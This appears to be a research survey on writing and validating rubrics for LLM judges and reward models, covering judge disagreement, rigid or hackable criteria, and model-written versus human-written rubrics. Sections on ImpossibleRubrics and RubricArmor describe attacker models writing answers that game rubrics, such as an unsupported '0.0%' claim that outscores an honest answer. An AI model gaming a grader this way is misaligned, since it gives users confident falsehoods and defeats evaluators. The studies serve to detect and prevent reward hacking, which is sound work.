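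Five judges form ten pairs. If three judges decide that a reply explains every technical term and two decide that it doesn't, 3 × 2 = 6 of the ten pairs disagree, a rate of 60%. For each rewrite, the editor sees the outputs the judges disagreed on and their reasons. The procedure may also attach examples that all five judges passed or all five failed.

Han and Kim applied this method to news summaries from SummEval, medical conversations from HealthBench and chat replies from USR. The rubrics contained 75 requirements, and the editor rewrote 23 of them. As a control, it also rewrote 23 of the others, chosen at random, in the same way. Han and Kim used human ratings only to test the result.

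Han and Kim measured agreement among judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of graders and for which 0 and 1 mean the same as they do for kappa. To measure agreement with people, they combined the five judges' scores and compared them with human ratings. The second measure differs between datasets, so its values are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Judges with each other: original | Disputed rewritten | Random rewritten | Judges with people: original | Disputed rewritten | Random rewritten |
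|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| USR | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed requirements raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Random rewrites had almost no effect, so editing alone doesn't explain the gain. Agreement with the experts showed no detectable change (−0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021).

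The other datasets showed no clear effect on either kind of agreement. On HealthBench, the editor rewrote only five of 34 criteria, and these applied to 15% of the test cases, so even a useful change would have been hard to see.

Han and Kim's explanation is that disagreement among judges can show that a requirement has several readings, but not which one the human raters had in mind. Suppose some judges take "is clear for older readers" to mean that the reply explains its terms, and others take it to mean that the reply is short. The editor can settle the disagreement by rewriting the criterion to require explained terms. But if older readers mainly struggle with long replies, the judges will now agree on the wrong reading.

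This fits the results, although the experiment didn't test it directly. Random rewrites gave slightly better agreement with people than disputed rewrites on all three datasets, but the differences could be due to chance. The editor came from the same model family as three of the five judges, so it may have favoured wording that those judges interpret the same way. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

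The procedure also tried the last step, replacing the judge with a program. The editor could assign a requirement to one of four programs, which detected repetition, cut-off endings, stray formatting and overlap with a source text, but it found none of them suitable for any of the 75 requirements. A larger set of programs might have suited some requirements, but most of what these rubrics covered was not surface form.

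A judge can misapply even a precise criterion. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim tested it on a reply that contained only questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply should fail but recorded the criterion as met, probably because the criterion describes something that should be absent. GPT-6 Luna also recorded it as met.

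### Specific checks for the wrong things

Judges can also apply a clear criterion correctly and still reject good work. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, measured how large this effect can be. They invented 12 cloud-computing systems, planted two security problems in each, and prepared 72 reports on them. Of these, 24 were correct and 48 had a single flaw, such as a missed or made-up problem. A report passed only if the judge answered yes to every check.

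The researchers wrote six checks for each system, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote twelve. Both sets were specific. In one system, a folder of payroll files was open to the public. One of the researchers' checks was whether the report identified that folder as exposed. Opus's checks also covered whether the report recommended closing the folder and whether it noted some minor missing protections. The reports weren't required to do either, so correct reports failed.

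| What the judge received | Correct reports passed, across three judges |
|---|---|
| A request for an overall verdict | 100% |
| General 1–5 scales, with a 5 needed to pass | 12.5–79.2% |
| Six hand-written checks | 95.8–100% |
| Twelve model-written checks | 0–4.2% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the judge, passed 95.8% of the correct reports under the hand-written checks and 4.2% under the model-written ones. Both sets caught every flawed report. Changing the judge moved either pass rate by at most 4.2 percentage points. All three judges were Claude models, so judges from different companies might have differed more.

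The general scales for groundedness, completeness and actionability provide some of the best evidence for the usual advice. With these scales, the share of correct reports passed ranged from 12.5% with Claude Haiku 5.5 to 79.2% with Opus 5.5. The models differed in how readily they gave a 5, and specific checks nearly removed this difference. Specific checks also helped the models catch omissions. When Sonnet 5.5 gave an overall verdict without any checks to apply, it passed every report that had missed a problem.

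Specific wording therefore made the judges consistent, but it didn't change whether a requirement was necessary. "Recommends closing the folder" would score much lower on the scale of intent necessity than "identifies the folder as exposed", though the two are about equally rigid.

When a report must pass every check, one grading mistake is enough to fail a correct report. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, independently, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct reports pass. Another model-written rubric in the study passed 5.6% of correct reports. Allowing one failed check raised this to 69.4%. Three rounds of the model reviewing and rewording its own rubric did not change the 5.6% pass rate.

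Human judgments of whole outputs can reveal a standard that the rubric missed. When Opus saw 36 reports labelled as pass or fail, one revision of the rubric raised the share of correct reports passed to more than 80%. On the eight systems for which Opus had seen no labels, the share was 75%. The labels were based on how the researchers had built the reports, but the researchers told Opus that security analysts had supplied them.

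The comparison favours the hand-written checks, because the people who wrote them had also planted the problems. But the effect also appeared, in a milder form, on RAGTruth, a set of answers that human annotators had checked against source texts. Without a checklist, the judge passed 80.6% of the faithful answers and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. With ten model-written checks, it passed only 41.2% of the faithful answers and caught 95.0% of the unfaithful ones. One of the checks failed any answer that drew a conclusion the source didn't directly support, while the annotators had accepted the small inferences needed to combine several passages.

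A developer who tests a rubric mostly on bad outputs could easily miss such a problem. The rubric that passed 5.6% of correct reports would give the right grade 89% of the time if nine out of ten reports in the test set were flawed, but 52% of the time if half were.

### Leaving room for unforeseen faults

Asgari and colleagues also tested the hand-written checks on problems the rubric writers hadn't known about. For each system, they added a real security problem of this kind and a report that failed to mention it. The hand-written rubric passed all 12 of these incomplete reports.

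The rubric that Opus had revised after seeing the labels caught all 12 incomplete reports. It included a broad check that the report mentioned every other weakness in the system's description, apart from some minor ones. When asked to review this rubric for ambiguity and gaps, Opus deleted the check from nearly every system's list, in one case calling it vague. The share of incomplete reports caught fell to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept a completeness check but turned it into a list of known items, and the share also fell to 25.0%.

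The check worked because it named no particular weakness. But unlike with "is clear for older readers", the judge had a full description of the system to compare with the report. A criterion can state exactly how the grader should check an output without specifying what the grader will find.

Asgari and colleagues also calculated how much each check contributed. They divided the credit for failing a flawed report equally among the checks that failed it, and divided the blame for failing a correct report in the same way. Of the 186 checks that models deleted while revising the rubrics, 78 had been the only check to fail some flawed report, and only 2 had failed a correct report. The models were therefore poor at identifying which checks did harm.

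### RIFT and the content validity ratio

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, give names to these problems in a taxonomy called RIFT. They developed its nine types of failure from expert critiques of 85 rubrics. Four of them bear most directly on how specific a criterion should be:

| Failure | What is wrong | Example for the grandparents |
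|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A word of praise or blame has no stated standard | "Is clear for older readers" |
| Ungrounded verification | The grader must check a fact without an answer, source or method | "Gets the history of blockchain right" |
| Rigid | The criterion is narrower than the request | "Contains the words 'account book'" |
| Hackable | A reply can pass by inflating an easily counted feature | "Gives at least five comparisons" |

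The remaining five are bundling several requirements, omitting a requirement, scoring one quality twice, grading the wrong objective and giving criteria the wrong weights.

A subjective word is not a failure in RIFT if the rubric explains how to apply it. For example, a rubric could specify that a reply is clear if it defines the main term and gives one example. Ungrounded verification can occur even when the wording is plain. A grader checking "The totals are correct" for 30 invoices without an answer key, for example, has to do all the sums.

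RIFT's "rigid" is also different from a high score on the rigidity scale. Under RIFT, "contains the words 'account book'" is a failure because nobody requested those words, but "has at most 120 words" is not, because the user set that limit.

Aich and colleagues then damaged good rubrics to see which failures their measurements could detect. They took 60 rubrics written by human experts, half for professional work and half for command-line tasks. For each of eight failures, they altered half the criteria in every rubric, which gave 480 damaged versions. For 15 of the rubrics, they also made versions with a quarter of the criteria altered and versions with three quarters altered, which added 240 for a total of 720. They tested faulty weights separately.

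One of their measurements, the *content validity ratio*, comes from a 1975 paper in personnel psychology. Each member of a panel votes on whether a criterion is essential. If *N* people vote and *n* of them call it essential, then

ratio = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2).

When four out of five call the criterion "says that no single bank controls the record" essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. When only one calls "contains the words 'account book'" essential, the ratio is −0.6. The ratio runs from −1 to 1, and a rubric's score is the average of its criteria's ratios.

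Making half the criteria rigid lowered this average by 0.87 for the professional tasks and 0.42 for the command-line tasks. Making half of them hackable lowered it by 0.80 for the professional tasks and 0.61 for the command-line tasks. Across all 60 rubrics, the average fall was 2.04 times its standard deviation for rigid criteria and 2.83 times for hackable ones, both very large effects. The average fell further as the share of altered criteria grew.

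Subjective language and ungrounded verification had no comparable effect on the ratio. This makes sense because a panel can consider clarity essential without knowing how to measure it. A writer could therefore use the ratio to notice that "account book" has made a criterion too narrow, but not that "clear" needs a better definition.

The panel was also simulated, with no human experts voting. GPT-5.5 generated five expert roles for each task, such as a cardiologist and a paramedic for a review of emergency heart care, and then voted in each role. The falling ratios therefore show that a language model judged the altered criteria less essential. Three other models together produced effects of similar size, so the result wasn't specific to GPT-5.5.

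Aich and colleagues told a model to make criteria unreasonably narrow or easy to game, so the alterations were probably cruder than a careful writer's mistakes. The researchers also measured only the rubrics, without using them to grade outputs, so the results don't show how many verdicts would have changed.

### Splitting criteria and wording them by intent

In the same experiment, merging pairs of criteria raised the rubrics' average relevance to the task, because each merged criterion covered more of it. But the merged criteria were harder to grade fairly, because it was unclear whether a reply that met only half of a criterion should pass. Mahmoud and colleagues had found that verifiers often accept such replies.

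Splitting criteria as finely as possible can also go wrong. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (June 2026), Mehta and colleagues recommend "maximum viable atomicity", which means stopping at the smallest unit that still has meaning. For example, a writer could split the criterion "says that a blockchain is hard to alter because many independent computers hold copies" into "mentions many computers", "mentions copies" and "says that a blockchain is hard to alter". A reply saying that a blockchain is hard to alter because one bank guards all the copies on its many computers would pass all three, even though its reason is wrong, so the cause and its effect belong in one criterion.

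More specific wording can still solve a problem. One of Mehta and colleagues' rubrics required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked the phrase "his heart" as a violation. The writer changed the criterion to specify the repetition of stressed consonants at the start of words. The judge then correctly graded one poem that met the criterion and one that broke it. The added detail helped because it stated what the writer had meant.

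Mehta and colleagues also advise wording criteria to fit the user's intent. In their example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A literal rubric might reward a list of beginner's vocabulary, and a model trained on it would learn to ignore the evidence that the user is advanced. Their rubric writers therefore read several replies and restate what the user wants and why before writing any criteria. The paper reports no experiment comparing rubrics written with and without this step, so the advice rests mainly on experience.

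The same step could change the grandparents' rubric. If the user mentioned that a caller was urging their grandparents to buy a cryptocurrency, comparing a blockchain to an account book would matter less. A better criterion might be "makes clear that a blockchain does not protect buyers from a dishonest seller", which is quite specific but leaves the wording open.

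## Do models write criteria that are too rigid?

Expert time is expensive, so developers often have language models write rubrics as well as apply them. Asgari and colleagues found that a model's checks can require unneeded steps and so reject correct work, but they studied only a few model-written rubrics. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues used RubricBench to compare model-written and human-written rubrics on a much wider range of requests and measured how rigid the criteria were.

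### Answers that look better than they are

RubricBench draws on public collections in which people had chosen the better of two answers to a request. Zhang and colleagues kept 1,147 pairs they expected to be difficult. Some requests combined several requirements, including unstated ones, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. In other pairs, the worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. They also kept pairs on which judge models had reasoned badly, for example by inventing a step.

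Two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping only criteria that both supported. Most of the finished rubrics had four to six criteria.

Each judge model chose between the two answers under three conditions: without a rubric, with a rubric it had written from the request, and with the human rubric. The table gives the share of pairs on which the model's choice matched the human choice. Guessing would score 50%.

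| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Every judge did better with rubrics it wrote itself, though most gained only a few points. Human-written rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. Extra computing power didn't close this gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% no matter how many rubrics it wrote for each request, up to 32, but reached 75.4% with just two of the human criteria.

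People had the same difficulty with machine-written rubrics. On a sample of 100 pairs, two human graders chose the better answer 92% of the time with human-written rubrics but 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini's accuracy on the sample fell from 83% to 54%. A more capable judge would therefore not have solved the problem, because the criteria pointed to the wrong answer.

The size of the gap depends on how Zhang and colleagues selected the pairs. Two judges scored well below 50% without a rubric, as one would expect from pairs selected to mislead them. On more ordinary pairs, a judge may not need a rubric. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on three general benchmarks, where its average accuracy was 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with its own. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a similar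 result for GPT-4o on JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Simple machine-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%.

### A small difference in rigidity

To find out what was wrong with the machine-written criteria, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 score 574 human-written and 732 machine-written criteria for rigidity and intent necessity. Intent necessity is how much the user's request calls for a criterion.

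| Measure | Human | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Average rigidity (1–5) | 3.26 | 3.39 |
| Share with a rigidity of 5 | 7.7% | 12.8% |
| Average necessity (1–5) | 3.83 | 3.68 |
| Share with a necessity of 1 | 10.1% | 17.9% |
| Share both rigid and unneeded | 8.4% | 13.7% |
| Correlation of rigidity with necessity | 0.306 | 0.133 |

Average rigidity differs by only 0.13, so the models did not write much stricter criteria overall. But they wrote more criteria with the top rigidity score of 5, such as demands for an exact keyword or format, and more that were both rigid and unneeded. The rigid and unneeded group is larger than the group that scored 5, so it must include some criteria that scored 4.

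The models' main fault was being strict about the wrong things. When people wrote strict criteria, these were somewhat more likely than looser ones to cover something the user needed, such as a word limit stated in the request. Strictness was an even weaker sign of necessity in the machine-written rubrics.

All these scores come from one small model, Haiku, and the study's human checks covered other steps. Reviewers had already removed inessential criteria from the human rubrics, yet Haiku rated 10.1% of the remaining ones as irrelevant or invented. Either the reviewers missed many bad criteria or Haiku misjudged some good ones. Such misjudgements could make the two sets look more alike than they are, or less alike if Haiku favours the way people phrase criteria.

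Excess rigidity is also too rare to explain the gap in accuracy. The share of rigid, unneeded criteria differs by about 5 percentage points, while accuracy differs by 22 to 28 points. A better explanation is that the machine-written rubrics omitted needed criteria. Zhang and colleagues found that five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria.

Between 54% and 76% of the machine-written criteria matched no human criterion. The study's term for this, the "hallucination rate", is too harsh, because two criteria matched only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. For the grandparents' request, "avoids the words 'node' and 'hash'" would not match "avoids unexplained jargon", even though it tests part of the same thing. A sensible criterion that the annotators had not thought of would also count as a hallucination.

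### An impossible program and a missing interest rate

In one RubricBench case, a user asked for Java code to translate SQL queries into MongoDB queries and "to handle all the cases". SQL is the standard language for databases made of tables, while MongoDB stores data as documents. The two work so differently that no program could realistically translate every query.

The human rubric required an answer to admit this, state which queries it would cover and provide code for those. The machine-written rubric required particular tools, including JSqlParser, a library the user had never mentioned, and treated "all the cases" as a requirement. Of two answers, the human rubric favoured the one that explained the problem and proposed a converter for a limited set of queries, while the machine-written rubric favoured the one that offered a partial converter and claimed that it handled everything.

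The demand for JSqlParser is a clear example of a rigid and unneeded criterion, but it probably didn't decide the verdict. The honest answer failed because it was not "complete", and it would still have failed without the library criterion. *ARES* (2026), a system that generates rubrics from documents, instructs its model to write criteria about meaning unless the task concerns format or exact wording. Such an instruction could prevent needless library requirements, but it wouldn't show that the task was impossible.

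Another user asked: "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The request doesn't give an interest rate, and it doesn't say whether 120,000 is a single deposit or a yearly one. Depending on what an answer assumes, the result could be any of these:

| Assumption | Savings after 30 years |
|---|---|
| One deposit at 3% a year | About 291,000 |
| One deposit at 5% a year | About 519,000 |
| A deposit every year at 3% | About 5.7 million |

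All three calculations are correct, so a criterion that checks only the arithmetic would accept any of them. The machine-written rubric checked the arithmetic and favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3% over one that asked the user for the rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to point out the missing information, ask for it and avoid calculating with guessed values.

People can also write criteria that are stricter than the user needs, and that last requirement may be an example. An answer that said "At 3% you would have about 291,000, but tell me your actual rate" would fail the human-written criterion, though many users would find it more helpful than a question alone.

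Missing criteria had the greatest effect on the roughly 80 pairs about safety. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 25.3% of them with its own rubrics and on 91.3% with the human ones. In one case, the request was for a sexualised description of a real celebrity, and the machine-written rubric checked whether the answer supplied the details, so a refusal failed. The criteria did not have to be unusually rigid for this to happen, because the rubric was written as if the request should be fulfilled.

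Detailed criteria written by models can be useful when a task requires specialist knowledge. *WebDevJudge* (2025), a study of how well models judge websites, found that models wrote precise and accurate criteria for specialised requests but sometimes split general requests too finely.

### Wrong verdicts from the right rubric

Even with human rubrics, no judge in RubricBench scored much above 85%. Some of the remaining errors came from how the judges applied the criteria. For example, one request concerned code for spacing out randomly placed planets, and the rubric required a complete replacement for an existing function. One answer supplied the whole function, and the other only a patch. The judge correctly noted that the patch failed this binding requirement, but treated the requirement as a preference and chose the patch because its explanation was better.

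Another rubric called for a screenplay about a real quarterback from the NFL, the American football league. One answer was a screenplay about an invented player. The other named a real quarterback but set the story in college football and wasn't a screenplay. The judge failed both answers on the NFL requirement, then chose the screenplay because it met four of the five criteria.

Zhang and colleagues count this as an error because the judge didn't prioritize the criteria as people had intended. But the judge counted the criteria an answer met, which is how an unweighted rubric score works. If the requirement for a real NFL quarterback mattered more than the others, it should have had more weight in the rubric.

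The rubric was also partly at fault in a case about advice on drinking water. Both answers met every criterion, so the judge added its own and chose the answer that seemed closer to "healthy hydration practices". A judge that must pick a winner has to do something like this when the rubric produces a tie.

Judges also had trouble rejecting both answers. In an example based on the SQL request, one answer's code would not compile. The other compiled but had only comments where the translation should have been. The judge chose the second because it compiled, although it didn't do the task.

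### Criteria learned from human choices

In June 2026, Sun and colleagues nearly closed the gap between human-written and machine-written rubrics on RubricBench by changing how a model comes up with criteria. A model usually reads a request and lists what a good answer would contain. Their model instead read two answers, one of which people had preferred, and proposed criteria that would tell them apart.

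The method collects these criteria in a shared bank and learns a weight for each. It then looks for pairs of answers that the current criteria rank wrongly or separate only narrowly, writes new answers that are plausible but worse, and adds criteria to catch them. For each new request, it selects six criteria from the bank before anyone sees the answers.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 83.1% for human rubrics and 59.0% for self-written ones. Much of the improvement came from weighting the selected criteria, since accuracy fell to 64.3% when they all counted equally. It fell to 73.5% when the model proposed criteria by describing a good answer instead of comparing two answers. Weighting the criteria seems to have been at least as important as wording them well.

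The method's training data came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed examples that overlapped with the test, but the method could still have learned the tastes of the people who made the original choices. The method also did worse than human rubrics on safety, scoring 83.8% against 92.5%.

The learned and human rubrics got similar numbers of pairs right, but not the same pairs. The learned rubrics alone were correct on 152 pairs, and the human rubrics alone on 155. In one of these pairs, the user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human rubric rewarded completeness, so it favoured a longer email that brought up language practice sessions the user had not asked to mention.

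Other automatic methods have not matched this result. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., October 2026) compared six approaches on RubricBench, including its own, and found accuracies from 52.4% to 59.8%. It counted only pairs whose scores clearly differed, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Three of the approaches used a rubric writer trained partly on human preferences (two used the same one), so training on preferences isn't enough by itself.

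Tkachenko and colleagues also describe a cheap test for misleading criteria. It compares how often answers from a stronger and a weaker model meet each criterion:

edge = pass rate of the stronger model − pass rate of the weaker model.

If 40% of the stronger model's answers and 80% of the weaker model's meet a criterion, the edge is −0.4, and the criterion probably rewards the wrong thing. The method deletes criteria with an edge below −0.1, along with any that a model flags as ones a weak or evasive answer could meet. This step raised the average rank correlation with expert rubrics only slightly, from 0.395 to 0.408. The test also depends on the stronger model giving better answers, which it may not do for requests like the one about savings, where a capable model might confidently fill in the missing rate.

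### A rubric that demanded 0.0%

A model in training will move toward whatever earns reward, but the wrong answers in RubricBench were not written to exploit a rubric. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, therefore tested rubrics against a deliberate attacker. They built 169 tasks, each with a small set of documents and a question that pressed for a conclusion the documents could not support. A hidden certificate for each task stated what an honest answer must acknowledge and must not claim.

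One task asked for the probability that ivermectin, a drug against parasites, prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The answer had to be a single percentage with one decimal place, contain no hedging, and be faithful to the documents. But the documents reported no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. An honest answer would explain that the documents don't provide a probability.

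Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric with seven criteria worth 100 points. One criterion gave 20 points for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. This confuses a lack of evidence with evidence that the drug never works. The rubric gave another 30 points for stating one number and for not hedging. An attacker's answer of 0.0% received 100 points, and the honest answer 36.

The 30 points show a limit of judging criteria by what the user requested. The user explicitly asked for one unhedged number, so those two criteria would score high on both intent necessity and rigidity. They still penalised the only honest kind of answer, because the user had asked for something impossible.

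For the main test, eleven models wrote rubrics without any warning that the tasks were impossible. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer to earn the highest score it could. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded this answer and a prepared honest one, and Opus 5 then compared the attacker's answer with the certificate. The attack succeeded if the answer violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest one. These are the success rates for some of the rubric writers and for two fixed rubrics:

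| Source of the rubric | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Fixed rubric that rewards decisive answers | | 64% |
| The certificate, turned into a rubric | | 0% |

The rates in the last column are high partly because the 45 tasks were chosen because attacks on them had already succeeded against at least two of three reference models. The 0% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the rubric and the final check came from the same certificate.

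The comparison with the fixed rubric bears more directly on rigidity. That rubric rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging, yet seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that were at least as easy to attack. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can guide an attacker. A criterion such as "states the threshold" shows an attacker exactly which unsupported claim to make. But Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 also wrote task-specific rubrics, and theirs were harder to attack than the fixed one. Specific criteria therefore don't always make a rubric easier to attack, and the study did not find out what made the difference.

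A general warning helped somewhat. When the researchers told three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence, the success rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was large enough that chance was an unlikely explanation, and that test did not correct for the number of comparisons.

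The exact rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. When Qin and colleagues changed only this model for one set of 45 attacks on Opus 5's rubrics, the success rate was 33% with Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two models counted all 15 of Opus 5's successful attacks as successful, plus many that it did not.

The rubrics did much better without an attacker. Claude Sonnet wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 of the hard tasks without seeing the rubric. On five tasks, none of its answers was honest, so there was no honest answer to pick. On the other 13, the highest-scoring answer was always honest. A rubric can therefore work well for choosing among a few ordinary answers and still be a poor reward for a model that has thousands of chances to find the rubric's flaws.

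### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such attacks to repair a rubric before it is used as a reward. One of its example rubrics omits a requirement. It checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Another has a criterion that is too vague. It asks for a definition of convergence without specifying what a correct one must say, so a wrong definition passes.

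Their method, RubricArmor, starts with an ordinary machine-written rubric and repeats the following steps:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task in some important way.
2. A verifier checks that the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric, using a record of earlier attacks so that it doesn't undo previous repairs.
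5. The verifier checks that the answer now fails at least one criterion, and a reviewer model checks the new wording.

For the grandparents' rubric, an attacker might write a reply that correctly says no single bank controls the record but adds that people always get stolen coins back. If no criterion covers false promises, the reply gets full marks, and the repair model has to add or change a criterion. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision.

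Yang and colleagues tested the repaired rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs. On average, they favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The rubrics hardly grew (on JudgeBench, for example, the average went from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria), so most of the improvement must have come from better criteria rather than more of them.

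Writing out the flawed answers was essential. When the attacker only described possible faults, average accuracy was 71.7%, little better than with the original rubrics. When it wrote an answer to satisfy the rubric without aiming for a fault, accuracy was 72.8%. A model seems to have trouble spotting the gaps in a rubric just by reading it, which fits Asgari and colleagues' finding that rounds of self-review did not fix a rubric.

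The size of the gain depended on the model that wrote the rubrics. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1, whose original rubrics were much better.

The repaired rubrics also worked better as rewards. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 real user requests, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with the original model and four other ways of writing rubrics. The smallest model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.6% to 18.2% after training with the original rubrics, and to 24.3% with the repaired ones. The difference was much smaller for the most capable model, which reached 41.7% with the original rubrics and 42.4% with the repaired ones. Correcting for length rules out one common form of gaming, but Yang and colleagues did not measure gaming directly.

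RubricArmor has no step that searches for good answers that fail, because its attacks search only for bad answers that pass. It instructs its models not to exclude correct alternatives, and the reviewer is supposed to catch criteria that do. But a reviewer that only reads a criterion may miss the problem, much as a model that only reads a rubric misses its gaps. Suppose the repair for the false claim about Paris is "says that Paris is in Europe". This criterion would catch the bad answer, but if a user asked for the capital of France, it would also fail the correct one-word reply "Paris".

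## How can the three kinds of check be combined in one score?

Even good criteria need a rule for turning their verdicts into one number, and the rule can decide which answer wins. Suppose a rubric for the grandparents' request has five items, and two answers get these results:

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Has at most 120 words" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Mentions banks" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
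| "Makes clear why nobody can secretly change an old entry" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| "Explains every technical term in everyday words" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| "Is engaging", rated from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Answer A is short but explains almost nothing. Answer B explains blockchain well in 134 words. Four simple rules score them very differently:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Surface checks alone | 2/2 = 1.0 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
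| Weighted sum of all five items | 2.25/7 = 0.32 | 5.75/7 = 0.82 |
| Weighted sum, but zero if any surface criterion fails | 0.32 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, but zero if any semantic criterion fails | 0 | 0.82 |

Surface checks alone suit a user who only needs to know whether the form is right, perhaps because a person will read the content later. The weighted sum suits a user who wants something short and won't mind 14 extra words. A required word limit makes sense if the explanation has to fit on a printed card. Required semantic criteria make sense if the grandparents are about to invest and a misunderstanding could cost them money. The user could send the same request in all four situations, so the rubric writer has to find out which one applies.

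### Code for form, a judge for the rest

All four rules assume that the verdicts are right. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested which verifier should supply those verdicts during training. The first test used pairs of replies in which one reply broke a constraint. Code alone picked the better reply in 60.6% of pairs that differed in length, format or keywords, but in 13.2% of pairs that differed in style or content. The reasoning model QwQ-32B, used as the judge, picked the better reply in 31.5% and 48.1% of these pairs, respectively. Using code for the first group and the judge for the second gave an overall accuracy of 58.1%, compared with 48.6% for code alone and 37.4% for the judge alone.

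Their training method, VerIF, uses the same division of labour:

1. A language model reads an existing instruction and response and writes down constraints that the response already meets, such as its style. A script derives a length limit from the response's actual length.
2. For each constraint on length, format or keywords, a model writes a short Python program. All other constraints go to the judge.
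3. During training, the model writes 16 replies to each prompt. The programs check their constraints, and QwQ-32B checks all the others in one pass.
4. The code verdict is 1 if the reply meets every constraint that code checks, and otherwise 0. The judge's verdict works the same way.

The reward is the average of the two:

reward = (code verdict + judge verdict) / 2.

Peng and colleagues mention multiplying the verdicts, but they trained with the average. If we leave out "is engaging", answers A and B each pass one side and fail the other, so both score 0.5 with the average and would score zero with multiplication. VerIF also treats semantic and vague constraints alike, so a demand for a poetic style and a demand for a particular fact count towards the same verdict.

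The training set contained about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Peng and colleagues checked the generated programs by hand and found almost no errors, but whether a program is correct still depends on conventions, such as what counts as one word. Their sample program for a word limit splits the text at spaces, so it counts "record-book" as one word, while IFEval's counter counts it as two. A reply right at the limit could therefore pass in training and fail on IFEval.

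The table shows the results of training an early version of Tülu 3 that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. CFBench covers many types of constraint, and the Multi-IF scores are for the third turn of a conversation.

| Verifier in training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code and judge (VerIF) | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| Judge for every constraint | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
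| Judge alone, ignoring constraints for code | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Code alone, ignoring constraints for the judge | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |

Training with code checks alone produced the worst trained model on all three benchmarks, even on IFEval, where programs can check every constraint. One likely reason is that about 78% of the training constraints were the kind the judge handles, so code alone left most of them unchecked. On CFBench, the model scored lower than it had before training.

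Giving every constraint to the judge lowered scores by only two to three points, which is surprising given its poor results on length and keywords in the first test. The choice of judge mattered more. With Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that doesn't reason at length, the IFEval score was 76.9. All the IFEval scores may be slightly too high, because Peng and colleagues also used that benchmark to choose which version of each model to keep.

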